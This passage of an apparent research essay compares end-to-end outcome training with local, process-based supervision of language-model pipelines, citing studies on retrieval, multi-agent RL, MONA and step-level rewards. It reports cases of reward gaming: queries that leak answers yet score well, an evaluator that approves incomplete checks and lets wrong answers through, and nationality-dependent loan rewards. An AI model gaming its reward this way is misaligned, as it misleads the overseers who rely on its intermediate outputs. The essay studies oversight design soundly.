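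Local feedback is also denser, because modules still receive it when the whole task fails. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a coach scores every action without a reference answer, so agents can learn even from tasks that fail entirely.

### How many examples each method needs

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) describes cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training separate modules with clear meanings. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worked at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, where acceptable failure rates are extremely low.

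Their argument starts with testing. If a system fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, a tester who sees only final results needs about $1/\varepsilon$ examples to see the first failure. Distinguishing an acceptable failure rate from one twice as high takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, and training the system probably takes many more.

Now suppose an accident happens only if several events coincide. For example, the camera misses a car, the radar misses it too, and the car is in a dangerous position. Call the events $z_1, \dots, z_T$, and suppose that none becomes more than $c$ times as likely when the earlier ones on the list occur. Then

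$$P(z_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } z_T) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t).$$

With three events that each have a probability of one in a million, and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, about 16 million examples in which none of the events occurs are enough to establish all three probabilities with 95% confidence. A tester who watched only for accidents would need more than $7 \times 10^{17}$ examples on average to see one. Each further event that an accident requires multiplies that number by about 900,000, but hardly changes the number of examples needed to test the events separately.

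This works only if the events are close to independent. Failures of a camera and a radar might be, but agents built on the same language model often fail on the same tasks. An accident must also require every event to occur, as in a system with backups. A query writer, a retriever and a reader form a chain in which any one failure can spoil the answer, so their failure rates add up instead of multiplying. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the whole system almost never fails when all its modules work, and checking that by observation would again take about $1/\varepsilon$ examples.

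The result concerns rare failures, not average accuracy, and the saving comes from observing the separate events, regardless of which score was used to train the modules. A tester could use the same method on a jointly trained car if its detector still reported cars accurately, but joint training doesn't ensure that it will.

Training time can also grow quickly when many untrained modules learn at once. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, stacked small networks that each had to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow middle layer. A single module learned this easily, but each added module increased the training effort roughly tenfold. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. The networks started from random weights, so no module received useful guidance until the others had learned something. Language-model modules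 can usually do their jobs fairly well before this training begins, so the problem should be milder for them.

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a system that adds memory to a frozen language model through 11 small adapters. Training the adapters jointly gave nearly random performance, while training each one on its own simple task produced a working system. Wind gave up on joint training early and calls the result an observation, not a controlled comparison. But the local tasks were easy, and an adapter that classifies relations, such as a person's profession, scored 100% on its own task while relation classification was only 47.3% accurate on the full benchmark.

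Other theoretical work favours final results. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from them is statistically no harder than learning from a score for each step, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. Their method takes recorded runs with only a total reward and fits step rewards whose sums match the totals. The error in predicting a new policy's performance is then at most proportional to

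$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of runs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. $C$ measures how much more often the new policy takes any particular step than the recorded runs did. If everything else stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires up to eight times as many runs for the same guarantee.

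This is consistent with the driving result, because learning to perform well is a different problem from ruling out extremely rare failures. Jia and colleagues also assume that the step rewards add up to the final reward. A rule such as "the query contains no candidate answer" is not part of that sum, so it can't be learned from any number of final results.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a model trained only on outcomes learns which steps are correct. One is a close link between correct steps and correct outcomes. A leaking query weakens that link because it breaks the specification but still leads to the right answer.

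### One pipeline tuned both ways

In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) tuned the same retriever and reader both separately and together. For separate tuning, they trained the retriever to match questions with passages people had labelled as relevant, and the reader to give the reference answer from passages the original retriever had found.

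For end-to-end tuning, they rewarded the retriever when its passages made the reader more likely to give the correct answer. They could use ordinary backpropagation because the retriever gives passages numerical scores, which two approximations, RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token, connect to the probability of the answer. In another version, they trained the reader first and then the retriever, both on the final answer.

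They used two retrievers and two readers, the larger of which had eight billion parameters. The table gives averages over the four combinations on HotpotQA and on PopQA, a set of questions that each need one fact:

| Tuning | F1 on HotpotQA | Hours | F1 on PopQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 0 | 18.6 | 0 |
| Retriever only, from labels | 20.8 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 0.4 |
| Reader only | 39.4 | 23.8 | 34.7 | 2.9 |
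| Both, separately | 40.2 | 27.4 | 43.2 | 3.2 |
| End to end, RAG-Sequence | 40.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | 7.9 |
| End to end, RAG-Token | 40.8 | 49.3 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| End to end, one module after the other | 41.3 | 61.0 | 43.7 | 9.4 |

End-to-end tuning scored between 0 and 1.2 points higher than separate tuning, but which method did better varied between pipelines. On HotpotQA, RAG-Token was 2.2 points ahead with one combination of models and 1.2 points behind with another. Lawton and colleagues conclude that the methods work about equally well, and they recommend separate tuning where labelled passages exist because it takes the least compute.

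End-to-end tuning did not make the retriever worse at finding relevant passages. With RAG-Token, the share of relevant passages among its top five results was 24.3% on HotpotQA, compared with 21.4% after training on labels. Lawton and colleagues think larger training batches might improve the version trained on labels. This retriever also had little room for role drift, since it could only choose passages, not add hints to them.

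The experiment mainly compares two ways of training the retriever, because the reader comes last and its local target is the same reference answer that end-to-end tuning uses. The researchers also chose each learning rate from nine values by the pipeline's final score, so final results had some influence even on the separately tuned modules. The jointly trained versions reused learning rates from another method and might have improved with their own. The researchers did not measure whether the reader still followed the passages it was given.

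### What agents gain by training together

Most studies of language-model agents compare different forms of end-to-end tuning. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, present a method called MHGPO for a query rewriter, a reranker and an answerer. All three use one shared model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, and receive the F1 of the final answer plus penalties for badly formed output. To see where the gain came from, the researchers trained only some of the roles:

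| Roles trained | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5 |
| All three | 49.5 |
| Rewriter only | 46.2 |
| Reranker only | 30.8 |
| Answerer only | 29.0 |
| All but the rewriter | 33.7 |
| All but the reranker | 46.8 |
| All but the answerer | 49.0 |

Training the rewriter alone produced about 88% of the gain, and leaving out the answerer reduced it by only half a point, although Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come from shaping the three roles jointly. Because the roles share a model, training the rewriter may also have improved the other two.

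None of these versions is local, because even a role trained alone learned from the final answer here. The version that Chen and colleagues call independent, which reached 45.6, isn't local either. It compares each role's outputs only with other outputs for the same input, but still scores them by the final answer.

Their other experiment is better evidence of what local feedback can add. When they removed the penalties for badly formed output and trained on the final F1 alone, F1 fell from 49.5 to 44.0. The rewriter produced 6.4 sub-questions per question instead of 2.0, and invalid document selections rose from 0.05% to 3.8%. With an older training method, MAPPO, F1 fell from 46.4 to 35.0. These penalties are very simple local rules, yet they improved the final answers. Each version trained for only one pass through the data, so longer training on the final reward alone might have corrected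 these habits.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, asked what training in a team adds to training alone. In 36 runs on mathematics and programming, with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, they rewarded every member of a team for the final answer. They used three kinds of team:

- **Voting:** three voters answer, and an aggregator settles on one answer.
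- **Workers:** an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.
- **Revision:** a generator answers, and an evaluator can send the answer back.

For comparison, a single model was trained to answer on its own, and copies of it filled every role. A voter's job is to answer correctly, so this training is close to local tuning for the voters. The teams of copies matched or beat the jointly trained teams of voters and workers. With the largest model, a voting team of copies answered about 71% of mathematics questions correctly. The jointly trained team reached 68% when the voters and the aggregator had separate weights, and 59% when they shared weights.

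Joint training produced a clear gain only for the revision team with separate weights. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, that team solved 57.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 49.9% for the single model answering once. The two roles had learned together to work around a limit on the length of each response. The generator finished its first attempt mainly when that attempt was likely to be correct. The evaluator sent unfinished attempts back, and the generator completed them on the next turn.

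A contract that required the evaluator to judge correctness would probably not have led to this strategy, so local tuning would have given up real performance here. But the trained evaluator let most finished wrong answers through, rejecting only 2 of 99 in one set of results. It had learned to check whether an answer was complete, although the name "evaluator" suggests that it checks whether the answer is correct.

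Once people notice such a strategy, they can write it down as a fixed rule. Zeng and colleagues found that a rule of sending back every unfinished attempt did about as well as the trained evaluator with the two larger models. Giving the single model a longer response limit also closed most of the gap at the larger sizes. The researchers trained each team only once per setting and treat differences below about two points as ties.

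### Step scores that come from final answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, report that rewarding separate steps works better than rewarding the final answer. Their method, ReasonRAG, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write queries, extract evidence and answer. They give these average F1 scores over five benchmarks:

| Training | Questions used | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
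| None | 0 | 32.8 |
| Reward for the final answer | 5,000 | 28.9 |
| Reward for the final answer | 10,000 | 39.9 |
| Rewards for steps | About 5,000 | 42.3 |

However, the step scores come from final answers. To score a step, Zhang and colleagues complete the task $k$ times from that point and calculate

$$Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i\,\alpha^{n_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the F1 of the $i$-th final answer, $n_i$ is the number of steps in that run, and $\alpha$ is a constant of at most 1 that favours shorter runs. This is an outcome-derived local reward. A query that already contained "New Zealand" would score well if it led to the right answer, and better still if it saved another search.

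The result therefore does not test local specifications, though it suggests that denser feedback reduces the number of questions needed. That evidence is limited, because the trained model could also have learned from the queries and answers of GPT-4o, a stronger model that produced the runs behind the step scores. The count of 5,000 questions also excludes the many completions that the scoring requires.

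*MultiAgent-OPD* (October 2026) combines final-outcome and per-token feedback in one pipeline. A leader that coordinates the work and an answerer that writes the result both learn from the final outcome. A searcher learns from a frozen teacher model, which gives feedback on each token the searcher writes. The final outcome is a direct measure of the answerer's work but a poor guide to the quality of any single search. The combined system did better than five search agents trained by reinforcement learning. How local the searcher's training is depends on how the teacher learned to recognise a good search.

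Developers may also need final results to arrange modules that already have contracts. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) builds programs from ten small operations whose outputs must pass checks on their type and content. A search compares a program's final output with the correct one, then works backwards to find what each earlier step must supply. When Bhat replaced this search with a random choice among programs whose steps had compatible interfaces, the median score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%.

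Bhat, who works at the company CoreThink AI, also reports an average lead of 27.8 points over reinforcement learning. That comparison uses separately published models, matched for either training data or size, so it does not compare two ways of tuning one pipeline.

### Right answers with sound steps

Researchers have compared feedback on steps with feedback on results for longer in mathematical reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained one version on its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people. The second method counts as process-based because every step serves as an example.

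At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a scorer. The last column gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contained at least one wrong step:

| The model learned from | Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
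| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but training on final answers left many more wrong steps. The step figures are imprecise because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8%, for example, could be anything from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether one rater's objection is enough to count a step as wrong.

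Uesato and colleagues found that scorers trained on final-answer labels agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels, but they warn that this may be specific to the dataset. A wrong step in school mathematics usually spoils the answer, whereas a leaking query in a pipeline can improve it.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels. Scorers trained on them did better than scorers trained on outcome labels at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Part of the gap came from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which are labeled correct when only the answer is checked. When a large scorer supplied the outcome labels, the scorers trained on them did noticeably better, but still worse than those trained on step labels.

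These studies relied on people or trained scorers to judge steps, but Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They first trained models on 10,000 chess analyses in a fixed format. During reinforcement learning, the program extracted claims from each analysis, such as the player's chance of winning after a move, and compared them with a chess engine's output. The reward combined the quality of the chosen move with scores for the claims, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model got wrong most often.

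| Model | Training | Best move found | Average error in stated win rates | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Examples only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Then reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
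| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Checking the claims did not reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, a much smaller model likewise answered about 76% of problems correctly with either reward, while its share of correct arithmetic steps rose from 65.8% to 90.5%.

The claims hardly improved the choice of move either, which suggests that the models did not depend much on the analysis they wrote. In a pipeline, the next module may see only the message, so requiring the message to be accurate could affect the final result more, for better or worse. Kim and colleagues also kept the reward for the move throughout, so their result supports adding local checks to a final reward but does not show how well the checks would work alone.

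### Who would keep the roles fixed

In its 2022 essay, Ought expected strong pressure to tune most digital systems for global metrics. Research on vision and language had moved from structured systems to end-to-end ones. The large AI laboratories also had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps.

Ought nevertheless thought that process-based systems could sustain themselves. Every proposed change would come with reasons for another part of the system to evaluate. If the only reason for changing a component's weights was a better final score, the evaluator would reject the change because the component might lose its clear role. Ought admitted that this works only within a single system and needs a fairly sharp line between clear and unclear roles. It also thought that laws or norms might help, and that a small amount of tuning on outcomes would be tolerable.

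The people who maintain a system can remove the evaluator's rule, and they have a reason to do so whenever a competitor's end-to-end system scores higher. Ought does not explain what would stop them.

Cost may be a longer-lasting reason to keep modules separate. A robotics company could combine a general vision network with a general movement network if both described objects in the same way. The makers of each network could then spread its training costs over many customers. Bhat used one library of operations for two benchmarks and needed only about 100 examples to assemble a program for a new task. End-to-end tuning would lose some of that saving because each customer would have its own version of the modules. The saving matters less when running a system costs more than training it.

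Giving each module a fixed role does not necessarily make a pipeline easier to understand. A pipeline with hundreds of local rules can behave in ways nobody foresaw, while a system trained for a known outcome may be fairly predictable under its training conditions. People with limited time might do better to specify the final result more carefully.

Byrnes expects the performance loss from process-based supervision to grow as AI becomes more capable. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he calls the loss "super high" for systems close to transforming the world, but possibly zero or negative for the AI of 2023. He is discussing Karnofsky's proposal, not narrow local specifications.

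Byrnes's main argument is that auditors lack the context to judge individual steps. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier how hot its factory tempers steel. An auditor might have to repeat much of the design work to recognise that this question advances the project, when perhaps a million similar ones don't. Byrnes adds that auditors will undervalue steps meant to gather information and reject good steps they can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which went against what Go teachers taught.

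A narrow specification avoids part of this problem, because a judge can check that a query asks for a particular fact without knowing whether the fact matters. Somebody still has to decide which facts to ask for. The designer of a fixed question-answering pipeline can make most of these decisions in advance, but in an engineering project they are a large part of the work. Byrnes also doubts that an AI limited to a small amount of hidden thinking per step would get much done.

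In return for the lost performance, a developer can replace parts separately. Lawton and colleagues trained their reader on passages from the original retriever, then switched to the tuned retriever without retraining the reader. This raised F1 on PopQA from 34.7 to 43.2. Tuning the retriever took 0.4 hours, while tuning the whole pipeline end to end took about 8 hours. The time saved would matter to a company that changes its document collection every month.

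Changing data can also reverse the order of the scores. Suppose end-to-end tuning raises accuracy by 7 points when the documents agree with the reader's memory and lowers it by 28 points when they contradict it, roughly the gaps that Cao and colleagues measured with and without Role Anchor. If the documents contradict the reader's memory for a share $q$ of questions, end-to-end tuning is better only when

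$$7(1-q) > 28q, \quad\text{so}\quad q < 0.2.$$

The two gaps come from different tests, so the threshold is only illustrative. A trivia service would probably stay well below it, but a shop whose prices change every week might not.

Some users lose only performance they did not want. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, MONA gave up 0.6 points of average reward per decision, all of which depended on the applicant's nationality. A lender that must not consider nationality has good reason to accept the lower reward. A maths tutor has a similar reason to accept some loss in exchange for sound steps, since a right answer with a wrong explanation can mislead a student.

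Buyers can easily compare the accuracy of two products, but they seldom see whether each module still does its job. Developers are therefore most likely to accept lower accuracy when customers, auditors or regulators examine the messages passed between modules. Developers have little reason to accept that loss if users can check the final result themselves and nobody reads those messages.
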